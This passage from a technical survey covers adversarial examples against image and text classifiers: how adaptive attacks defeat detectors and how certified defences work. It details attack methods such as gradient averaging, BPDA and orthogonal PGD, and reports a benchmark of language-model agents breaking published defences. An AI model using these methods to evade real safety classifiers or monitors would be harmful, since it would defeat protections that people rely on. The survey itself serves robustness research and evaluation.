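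In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used this and other new loss functions to attack ten published detectors. Some of these used a second network trained on attacked images, and others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's internal features. A few checked how the prediction responded to blur or to dropout, which switches off random neurons. An attacker who knew the detector could defeat all ten. The dropout detector did best, forcing the largest increase in perturbation size. The study covered only small pictures, from MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it showed that several supposedly intrinsic properties of adversarial examples were only properties of the attacks that researchers had tried.

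Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet in the same paper, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined without new techniques, even though almost all of these defences had passed an adaptive test.

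### Gradients through random and non-differentiable steps

Many detectors and defences contain a step that disrupts an ordinary gradient attack. Some draw fresh random probes each time, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which estimates the gradient of the average output:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

Here r is the random draw, and r₁ to rₙ are n independent draws. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws reduces its random error by a factor of about 6.3, the square root of 40.

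ME-Net is a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Its original evaluation restarted the attack several times but did not average the gradient at each step. Restarts are a poor substitute for averaging because each restarted attack still follows gradients that suit only one mask of deleted pixels at a time. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reproduced the original attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the classifier was 35% accurate. Averaging over 40 random masks lowered this to 15%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, which was worse than the 40% or more that the same network design reached with adversarial training alone.

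Other steps, such as the rounding in feature squeezing, have no useful gradient. With backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real step to compute the output but replaces it with a smooth function to compute the gradient. The usual replacement is the identity function, which treats the rounded pixel as if it were the original one. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.48 and the defence rounds it to 3 bits. If the classifier's gradient points towards a brighter pixel, the attacker keeps raising it in small steps. The rounded value stays at 3/7 until the pixel passes 0.5, then jumps to 4/7.

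When computing gradients, an attacker can reasonably replace a preprocessing step with the identity function only if the step roughly preserves the picture. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that ME-Net's reconstruction did not, because its output looked much like the picture with the pixels missing. An attack using the approximate gradients still cut accuracy to 15%, and a more careful approximation made the attack slightly less effective.

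### Obscured gradients

A gradient attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the gradient doesn't lead to one. The two failures look the same in a table of results. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can cause the second kind of failure. Its gradients may be missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable step, they may vary randomly, or they may become extremely small or large as they pass through a long computation. Seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on such effects. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

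In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) cleaned images before classifying them, for example by rebuilding them from small patches of other images. They attributed the strength of their best methods to randomness and to steps that cannot be differentiated, and reported that the best one stopped 60% of strong attacks by an opponent who knew the classifier but not the defence. Adaptive attacks later broke this kind of defence by averaging over the randomness and approximating the missing gradients.

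Three checks can suggest that a search failed for lack of a good gradient. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack, and an attacker with the network's weights should do at least as well as one without them. Success should also approach 100% as the allowed change to the picture grows, since an attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture. If a result fails any of these checks, the attack probably needs repair. Passing all of them is weaker evidence that the attack is sound, because an attack with smooth gradients can still follow the wrong objective.

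### Objectives that don't match the attacker's goal

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. They found inconsistent ones even in careful evaluations. One of the thirteen defences they studied combined an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with ten adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. After the classifier chose a label, the detector for that class decided whether to accept the picture. The design was simple, its gradients seemed sound, and the researchers at first expected it to withstand their attacks.

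The original adaptive attack first made the classifier choose any wrong label, then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector had the highest score. Suppose the classifier labels a cat picture "dog", and the detectors accept scores above zero. If the dog detector gives −2 and the fox detector gives 1, the attack raises the fox score to 2, 3 and 4. Its loss keeps improving, but the dog detector still rejects the picture.

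Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues fixed a target class in advance. If the target is "dog", their attack pushes the classifier towards that label until it has a small lead, then uses the rest of the perturbation to evade the dog detector. The attack repeats the search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point, which suggests that the attack was already close to the limit of this approach. The accuracy of a second version of the defence, which used the ten detectors as the classifier, fell from 55% to 37%.

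### Stable under noise but close to a boundary

Attackers usually evade noise-based checks by moving the image far past the decision boundary, as OptMargin does. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a test for images that lie too far from a boundary. Its detector accepts an image only if it passes three tests.

1. Gaussian noise must not change the class probabilities much. The score is the L1 distance between the probabilities before and after the noise.
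2. A gradient attack aimed at a randomly chosen other class must reach that class within a limited number of steps.
3. A gradient attack aimed at any other class must also succeed within a limited number of steps.

The defender attacks every image it receives and flags the image as suspicious if the attack is too hard. This check needs the classifier's gradients as well as its output, and it took about five seconds for a clean ImageNet image.

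A clean photograph can be stable under random noise and also close to a boundary because the two tests measure distance in different directions. In the flat-boundary model, an ImageNet picture with 150,528 pixel values might lie an L2 distance of 0.31 from the boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, only about one noisy copy in a thousand crosses. A gradient step can change every value at once so that each change moves the picture towards the boundary. If the direction perpendicular to the boundary is spread over the pixels roughly like random noise, changing each value by 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, moves the picture about 0.31 towards the boundary.

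Yu and colleagues built an attack on the noise test alone. It aimed for the clean picture's probabilities with those of the true class and the target class swapped, rather than for near-total confidence in the wrong class. For example, a cat picture with 70.5% for "cat" and 25.9% for "dog" would aim for 25.9% for "cat" and 70.5% for "dog". They chose this target because an overconfident prediction tends to change more under noise, which would help the detector. They also added the expected change under noise to the loss. After about 100 steps, the attacked ImageNet pictures were as stable as clean ones, and they later became more stable. But nothing in the attack kept them near the decision boundary, and they moved far enough from it that the second test could identify many of them.

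To attack the full detector, Yu and colleagues used a loss with one term for the wrong label, one for stability under noise, and one for each of the two boundary tests. The table gives detection rates on ImageNet for the PGD-based version, at a false positive rate of 20%. The learning rate controls the size of the optimiser's steps.

| Learning rate | Noise test alone | Targeted boundary test alone | All three tests |
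|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it got worse at passing the boundary test. At a false positive rate of 20%, the combined detector always caught at least 49% of attacks, while feature squeezing caught almost none. At a rate of 10%, the lowest share the combined detector caught was 26.4%. Both false positive rates would be hard to use in practice, since the detector would reject one in five or one in ten clean pictures. However, Yu and colleagues allowed the attacker a large L-infinity budget of 0.1, which often left visible distortion.

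Clean pictures meet both requirements, so the requirements can't be incompatible in themselves, though the paper describes them as mutually exclusive for an attacker. In the flat-boundary example, a wrongly labelled picture 0.31 past the boundary would pass both tests, as a clean one would. The experiment shows only that one search, with one set of weights, failed to find many such pictures.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues doubted that the search worked well. Three of the four terms had no adjustable weights of their own, so the term for the wrong label could easily dominate the others. They also noticed a strange gap in the results for attackers who ignored the detector. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector missed 8.5% of attacks that used the cross-entropy loss but 32% of those that used the difference between logits, even though the two losses normally perform almost equally well.

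The gap arose because the published code left out the sign function. Standard L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so its steps are the same size however strong the gradient is. The cross-entropy gradient can vary by several orders of magnitude with the classifier's confidence, so without the sign, an attack can take steps that are far too small. The gradient of the difference between logits doesn't shrink in the same way.

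Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including this detector. They list four principles behind their attack: addressing the defence as a whole, concentrating on the parts that matter, choosing an objective that is easy to optimise, and making sure that improving the objective improves the attack. An attacker only has to pass each threshold, not make the picture as stable or as close to the boundary as possible, so a range of distances between those two extremes is acceptable.

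### Attacks designed for many detectors

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that attacks which combine fooling the classifier and evading the detector in one loss often use too much of the perturbation on one goal and undo progress on the other. Their method works on one goal at a time. While the label is still correct, it takes a step to fool the classifier. Once the label is wrong, it takes a step to lower the suspicion score, and it returns to the classifier if the label becomes correct again.

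Each step also avoids the direction that matters for the other goal. If g_C is the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_D the gradient of the detector's, the attacker removes from g_D the part that lies along g_C:

g_D⊥ = g_D − [(g_D · g_C) / ‖g_C‖²] · g_C

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, and the gradients are g_C = (1, 0) for the classifier's loss and g_D = (−0.6, 0.8) for the suspicion score. A small step against g_D lowers the suspicion score as fast as possible, but it raises the classifier's loss by 0.6 times the length of the step. The projected gradient is (0, 0.8). A step of the same length against it lowers the suspicion score 80% as fast and barely changes the classifier's loss. This holds only for small steps, because both gradients change as the picture changes. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projected gradient is zero, and the attacker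 needs another method.

Bryniarski and colleagues used the method against four published detectors and reduced both the classifier's accuracy and the detection rate to 0%. One of the four compared the outputs of two classifiers, and the others examined pixel statistics or internal activity. The result is strong evidence against those four. However, the method still needs a usable gradient from the detector, so attackers still need averaging when the detector has random steps and BPDA when it has non-differentiable ones.

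With the statistical indistinguishability attack, an attacker does not have to design a new objective for each detector. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, optimise attacked images so that the network's internal representations of them follow the same distribution as those of natural images. Attacks that match each image to a single clean one can produce images that look unusual as a group. The log-odds mimicry images, for instance, reached extreme values less often than clean ones, which helped a retrained detector to find them. Kaya and colleagues found that images can be indistinguishable at one layer of the network but not at another, so their attack covers all layers together.

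The attack was reportedly effective against four detectors that judge single images, two that look for a shift in a whole dataset, and one that looks for inputs unlike the training data. Since the classifier computes its logits from its last internal layer, the attack should also make the outputs look natural. A detector that alters the picture, for example by blurring it or adding noise, could still find a difference, because two pictures with matching representations may no longer match after the change. The attacker would then have to match the representations of the altered copies too.

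Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could carry out such attacks in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that gives a model the code of a published defence to break. Their agent broke 75% of the defences rewritten as exercises but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Part of the difficulty was handling messy research code. These rates are for models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what later systems can do.

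### A stability penalty that can hold the label in place

The most recent evaluations still depend heavily on the attacker's objective. Kalita and Singh tested their combined stability score, which uses six mild probes, against an attack that maximises

CE(z(x′), y) − λ · averageₖ [ CE(z(Tₖx′), ŷ(x′)) + |c(Tₖx′) − c(x′)| ]

CE is the cross-entropy loss, y is the true label, ŷ(x′) is the classifier's current label for the attacked image, c is the classifier's confidence and Tₖ is the k-th probe. The first term pushes the prediction away from the true label. The second term favors images that keep their current label and confidence under the probes. The attacker used BPDA for JPEG compression and drew noise independently of the defender. The table gives the results for four CIFAR-10 networks and 20 attack steps.

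| Budget | Weight λ | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can fool the classifier or keep the image stable under the probes, but rarely both. With λ = 5 at 4/255, the attacked images usually looked more stable than clean ones, but 94% of them kept their original prediction, so the AUROC of 0.09 mostly reflects failed attacks. Within the attacked images, the score still separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.86, so the few successful attacks may have been easier to detect than the attacked images as a whole.

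The formula itself gives a reason to doubt that the trade-off is as severe as it looks. At the start of the attack, the classifier's current label is usually the true one, so the stability term rewards the attacker for keeping the true label on the probed copies. If the probes change the picture very little, CE(z(Tₖx′), y) is close to CE(z(x′), y), and the whole objective is roughly

(1 − λ) · CE(z(x′), y)

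With λ = 1, the two terms nearly cancel. With λ = 5, the objective becomes −4 times the original loss, so maximising it makes the correct label harder to change. The two terms start to reinforce each other only after the label has changed.

An attacker could avoid this by choosing a wrong class in advance and optimizing for it on both the attacked image and the probed copies, as OptMargin and the targeted attacks above do. The attacker could also change the label first and add the stability term afterwards. Kalita and Singh tried neither, and they do not claim that their score is robust to stronger attacks. Even without these changes, 86% of attacks at 8/255 changed the prediction at λ = 1 and the AUROC was only 0.67, which is discouraging for a defender.

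### Agreement between two vision tasks

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the outputs of two models with different tasks. In a driving scene, an object detection model draws a labelled box around each object, and an instance segmentation model marks each object's exact outline. A detection from one model matches a detection from the other if they have the same label and their areas overlap enough. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two models' shares of matched detections, and a low score triggers an alarm. If the first model finds ten objects, the second finds eight and six match, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

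Chen and colleagues attacked one model at a time on 1,000 driving images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The best pairs of models detected the attacks with an AUROC of 0.999, and all thirty pairs exceeded 0.85. In the best pairs, the two models had similar designs. An attack on one model transferred to the other but produced different false objects, so their outputs disagreed strongly.

They then tried a joint attack, which raises the losses of both models, and an adaptive attack, which also rewards agreement between them:

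β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

L_det and L_seg are the two models' losses, and L_con measures how similar their candidate objects are. The table shows the results for one pair. Mean average precision measures how well a model finds and labels objects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pictures | Consistency score | Precision, object detection | Precision, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.91 | 29.8 | 19.8 |
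| Attack on object detection | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Attack on segmentation | 0.06 | 18.2 | 0.01 |
| Joint attack | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.52 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Giving agreement more weight made the attack harder to detect, but the AUROC was still 0.95 at β = 0.995. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detector is effective against the adaptive attack, but they acknowledge that the attack's loss function could be improved.

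An attacker could probably improve this attack in two ways. The loss compares the models' candidate objects before a filtering step removes duplicates, while the detector compares the final lists, so a better loss value may not raise the consistency score. The attack also destroyed nearly all of both models' precision, which is much more than many attackers would need. Suppose a scene contains ten objects, and the attacker only wants the car to miss one pedestrian. If both models miss that pedestrian and still agree on the other nine objects, the consistency score is a perfect 1.0. Chen and colleagues did not test such a narrow attack, and a score based only on agreement could not detect it if it succeeded.

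## What can be proved about label changes and detection

Every detection rate so far depends on which attacks the researchers tried. A proof can cover every perturbation up to a stated size, including ones that nobody has tried. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls a classifier certifiable if a program can compute, for a given input, a radius within which the label provably stays the same. This radius is called a certificate. Researchers have proved such results for both classifiers and detectors, but mostly for small perturbations. The methods also often require heavy computation or raise many false alarms.

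### A vote over noisy copies

Cao and Gong's region-based classifier takes a vote over random points around an input, and the OptMargin attack defeated it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a similar vote a guarantee. They start from any classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original classifier is most likely to give a noisy copy. If that label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within an L2 distance of

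R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are shares of noisy copies, not softmax probabilities, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. If p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28. With σ = 0.25, R is then 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

The proof bounds how quickly the vote could change as an attacker moves the input. For two classes, Cohen and colleagues show that the worst classifier consistent with p_A has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation. Earlier sections used this flat boundary as a simplification. In that model, 10% of noisy copies cross the boundary when it is 1.28σ away, which is 0.32 for σ = 0.25. The radius is the largest that anyone can prove from p_A and p_B alone.

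Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it. The program uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. It then uses one minus that bound for p_B. The number of copies limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label. With σ = 0.25, the limit is about 0.95 for 100,000 copies and 0.38 for 100. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

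The table gives the results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the one in the first column.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small for pictures of this size. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 8/255, the usual L-infinity test limit, has an L2 norm of 12.2.

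### What the certificate adds, and when the classifier abstains

If a label-flip check finds no changed labels among noisy copies, the defender learns only that the received label survives that noise, which an attacker can arrange. The defender can also learn about the original picture from a smoothing certificate. If the attacker moved the picture by less than the certified radius R, the original lies inside the certified region, so the vote would have given it the same label, however the attacker chose the perturbation.

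The certificate doesn't help if the attacker moved the picture further than R, and a wrong label can have a large certified radius too. The certificate also doesn't show that the original label was right, and it applies to the vote rather than to the ordinary classifier's prediction.

The certification program abstains if it can't establish that p_A is above one half. A faster program, which returns a label without a radius, abstains if the leading label isn't clearly ahead. On ordinary ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.25, the faster program abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force the faster program to abstain with a perturbation slightly smaller than R, by making the top two labels almost equally common. An attacker can therefore prevent the system from answering even within the certified region.

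Abstentions can distort an evaluation, whether they are left out or allowed. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which applies smoothing to privacy, counts them when it reports certified radii, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. In its tests of practical attacks, it makes the classifier always return a label, so that an attack can't fail merely because the classifier abstained.

### Certified bounds on confidence

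Like a label-flip check, the vote does not use the classifier's confidence in each copy. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that certified radii correlated very little with confidence, and that many ImageNet pictures had a large radius but low confidence. They therefore average each class's softmax probability over the noisy copies and prove a limit on how far a perturbation can move that average.

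Their simpler bound uses only the average, p. Within a distance R, the average stays at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ). This allows for a worst case in which the class's probability is 100% on one side of a flat boundary and zero on the other. If the probability of "dog" is instead 55% at every point the noise can reach, no perturbation can change the average. Yet with σ = 0.25, the simpler bound guarantees an average above one half only up to a distance of 0.03.

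The stronger bound uses the spread of the probabilities. For a list of thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, let pⱼ be the share of noisy copies that give the class a probability of at least sⱼ. Within a distance R, the average is at least

s₁ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − R/σ) + Σⱼ₌₂ⁿ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − R/σ)

Suppose 99% of copies give "dog" at least 60%, half of them give it at least 90%, and R equals σ. The bound is 0.6 × 0.908 + 0.3 × 0.159, or 59%, so "dog" keeps more than half of the average probability and remains the label. With these shares, the average could be as low as 74%, and the simpler bound would then guarantee only 37%. In practice, the defender estimates the shares from 100,000 copies and allows for an error of about 0.6 percentage points in each.

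Such bounds limit attacks like Galil and El-Yaniv's, which change the confidence but not the label. The lower bound limits how far an attacker can reduce the average, and a matching upper bound limits how far they can raise it. Kumar and colleagues tested only the lower bound. Neither bound makes the confidence accurate. If a classifier is overconfident on clean pictures, the bounds only limit how far an attacker can move its confidence from that inflated level.

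### A no-flip certificate for mild probes

Kalita and Singh describe a certificate that needs much less computation, only one forward pass for each new image. It relies on their flip inequality, under which a probe can change a label only if √2 times the movement of the logits is at least as large as the margin. The defender prepares a threshold in advance and compares each new image's margin with it.

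1. Apply the six mild probes to each of n calibration images, and record the largest value of √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ for each image, where Δ is the movement of the logits. This step needs no labels.
2. Choose a limit β, such as 5%, and sort the n values from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up.
3. Certify a new image if its margin is greater than q.

With 1,000 calibration images and a β of 5%, q is the 951st smallest value. If a probe would change the label of a certified image, then by the flip inequality that image's value of √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ is at least its margin, which is greater than q. If a new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 images is equally likely, its value is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks. Only 50 of those ranks are above q, so the chance of certifying an image whose label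 a probe would change is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%.

Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs, and none broke the limit.

| Limit β | Images certified | Certified but changed, worst run | Accuracy, certified | Accuracy, not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The 5% limit is weaker than it may sound, because it applies to the share of all images that are both certified and unstable. With 23.2% of images certified, more than a fifth of those could change label without exceeding the limit. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the certificate covered an average of only 1.2% of images, so the average would have stayed within the limit even if all of them had changed label. In practice, only about 0.1% of certified images changed label. Coverage was highest for vision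 transformers on STL-10, another set of small photographs, at 63.5%.

The certificate covers six mild probes on images drawn from the same source as the calibration set. It doesn't cover perturbations an attacker chooses, and attacked images aren't exchangeable with clean ones. PGD tends to raise the margin, so an attacked image may pass the test more easily than the original did and have its wrong label certified as stable.

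### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr asks more generally whether detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly. He proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2. A detector is robust at distance ε if it accepts the clean picture x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of x. The new classifier never rejects an input.

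1. Run the detector on the received input. If the detector accepts the input, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search everything within ε/2 of the received input for another input that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the received input, the label is correct, because the input is within ε of x. If the detector rejects it, the search will still find an accepted input, since x is within ε/2 and the detector accepts x. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from the received one, and therefore at most ε from x. Since the detector accepts that input, its label is also correct. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

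This classifier is impractical because, for a neural network, finding an accepted input or establishing that there is none can take far too long. But building it from the detector requires no retraining or extra data. Tramèr argues that the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of data rather than of computing power. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures but does much worse on new ones. A very robust classifier would therefore be a surprising discovery even if it were slow. He acknowledges that nobody has proved extra computation can't help.

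### Checking claims of strong detection

Reviewers can use the reduction to check a detector's published results. They add up the classifier's ordinary error rate, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks it misses, then subtract the total from 100%. This gives the minimum robust accuracy that the results imply, which they compare with the accuracy of the best known classifier at half the perturbation size.

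One CIFAR-10 detector had an error rate of 5% on ordinary images, a false positive rate of 20%, and a miss rate of 19% against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0. These rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, so a slow classifier could reach the same accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%, and he concludes that stronger attacks could probably break the detector. The detector's MNIST results were even less plausible, because the attack budget was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

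Feature squeezing's ImageNet results implied 67% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, where the best classifier reached 54%. For Yu and colleagues' three-test detector, the corresponding figures were much closer, at 7% and 5%. A detector can pass this check and still be weak, as the log-odds test did.

### Detectors with a proof

A defender can build a provable detector by flagging every input whose label can't be certified, meaning proved to stay the same under any perturbation of size r or less. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, train networks for which such proofs are possible. Their method computes a larger, simpler region that contains all the activations these perturbations could produce, and checks whether the label could change anywhere in it. If the received picture is certified as "dog", the network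 labels every picture within r of it "dog", including the original if an attacker changed it by r or less. The detector therefore flags every attack of size r or less that changes the label. It also flags some clean pictures, either because they are close to a decision boundary or because the enclosing region is too large.

If the clean picture is itself certified at radius r, the protection extends to perturbations of size 2r, as in Tramèr's conversion of a classifier into a detector. The point halfway between the original and attacked pictures is within r of both, so they can't both be certified at radius r with different labels.

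Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, add an "abstain" class to the network. A perturbed picture counts as safe if the network provably gives it either the correct label or "abstain". Tramèr compared the results on CIFAR-10 with those of a leading certified classifier at half the perturbation budget.

| Detector's L-infinity budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified accuracy of the classifier at half the budget |
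|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The reduction implies that these figures should be similar, and they differ by at most two percentage points. Allowing the network to abstain therefore roughly doubled the perturbation size it could handle at a given accuracy. But at 8/255, the proof still covered little more than a third of the test images.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) extended the method to several abstain classes in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. Simply adding classes didn't work because the network assigned all the attacked pictures to a few of them, so the researchers changed the training to spread the pictures more evenly.

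*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) gives a probabilistic guarantee for attacks that start from a training picture. With a chosen probability, either the classifier abstains or the perturbation is larger than a minimum size that the defender can calculate. The proof assumes a known limit on how fast the network's internal features can change as the pixels change.

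### A provable threshold on the margin

If a network's logits have a Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d moves the logits by at most L · d. If an attack of size ε changes a picture's label, removing the perturbation would change it back, so by the flip inequality, the attacked picture's margin is at most √2 · L · ε. A defender who rejects every input with a margin at or below that value will catch every successful attack of size ε or less.

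*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases a detector on this relationship. Like SafetyNet's ratio rule, the detector applies a threshold to the margin, but its threshold comes from a proof. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold would be 0.71. PGD could produce a margin of 6 within the same budget only if L were at least 8.5. However, the known bounds on L for ordinary networks are far too large to be useful. An L of 100 would give a threshold of 71, which would reject practically every picture.

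Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network whose design guarantees that L is at most 1. The detector provably caught every successful attack within the budget and raised fewer false alarms than the other certified detectors they compared, but such networks are less accurate on clean pictures. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate L near each input by perturbing the input and measuring how the output responds. The proof holds only where the estimate is large enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the budget, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them. An attacker might be able to find pictures for which the estimate is too small.

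The main drawback is false alarms. With an L2 budget of 0.5, one version of the detector flagged 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so its high detection rate meant little. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. On a vision transformer with a budget of 0.1, the detector caught every attack and flagged only 3.6% of clean pictures. But that budget is so small that, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness level.

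Zhang and colleagues contrast their guarantee with the one for an earlier detector by Shumailov and colleagues, which may miss attacks but certifies that everything it flags is adversarial. The better choice depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm does more harm. An operator who expects few attacks and has to review every alarm might prefer the earlier guarantee.

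## The same comparisons for text, speech and language models

Adding faint noise to a picture leaves it looking the same, because pixel values are almost continuous. In text, the smallest change a defender can make is to one character or word, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Noise can be added to speech recordings, but a speech recogniser returns a transcript instead of one label from a fixed list, and a language model may return several paragraphs. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, point out that transformations have to suit the type of data.

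### Replacing rare words

A common attack on a text classifier swaps a few words for synonyms until the label changes. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues noticed in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) that the substitutes tend to be rarer than the originals. They studied PWWS, which favours the synonyms that most reduce the true class's probability. On IMDb film reviews, the words it replaced typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, and their substitutes about 80 times.

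Their detector swaps rare words for common ones and measures the effect.

1. Classify the text X and record the predicted label y and its probability.
2. Find every word that is rarer in the training data than a chosen limit.
3. Replace each of these words with the most common of its synonyms and near-synonyms, if that is more common than the word itself.
4. Classify the new text X′ and raise an alarm if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y exceeds a threshold γ.

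The score is the absolute drop in confidence, as in the metamorphic test for images. In one example, a classifier labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. The attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the label became negative with 56.3% confidence. When the detector put the original words back, confidence in the negative label fell from 56.3% to 0.1%, so the score was 0.56.

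Against PWWS on a RoBERTa classifier, the detector caught 76.4% of successful attacks on IMDb reviews and flagged 9.3% of clean ones. On SST-2, a set of much shorter film-review extracts, it caught 65.6% and flagged 11.4%. Mozes and colleagues also tried limiting the attacks to substitutes as common as the original words. The attacks were then much less successful because fewer substitutes were available. The experiment was preliminary, and they left open whether the detector would catch attacks that barely change word frequency.

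### Removing one word at a time

Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, look for words with too much influence on the prediction. They replace each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and compute

WDR(xᵢ) = f(x∖xᵢ)_y* − max_{y≠y*} f(x∖xᵢ)_y

Here f gives the logits, y* is the label predicted for the full text, and x∖xᵢ is the text without word xᵢ. The score, called the word-level differential reaction, is the logit of y* minus the highest logit of any other label, both computed after the word is removed. A negative score means that removing the word changed the predicted label.

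One review called a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke", and the classifier labelled the review negative with a margin of 6.89. Removing "worst" reduced the margin to 3.43 but did not change the label. An attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", which made the label positive with a margin of 4.02.

| Word removed from the attacked review | Score |
|---|---|
| tough | −3.64 |
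| silly | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 0.79 |
| realized | 2.43 |

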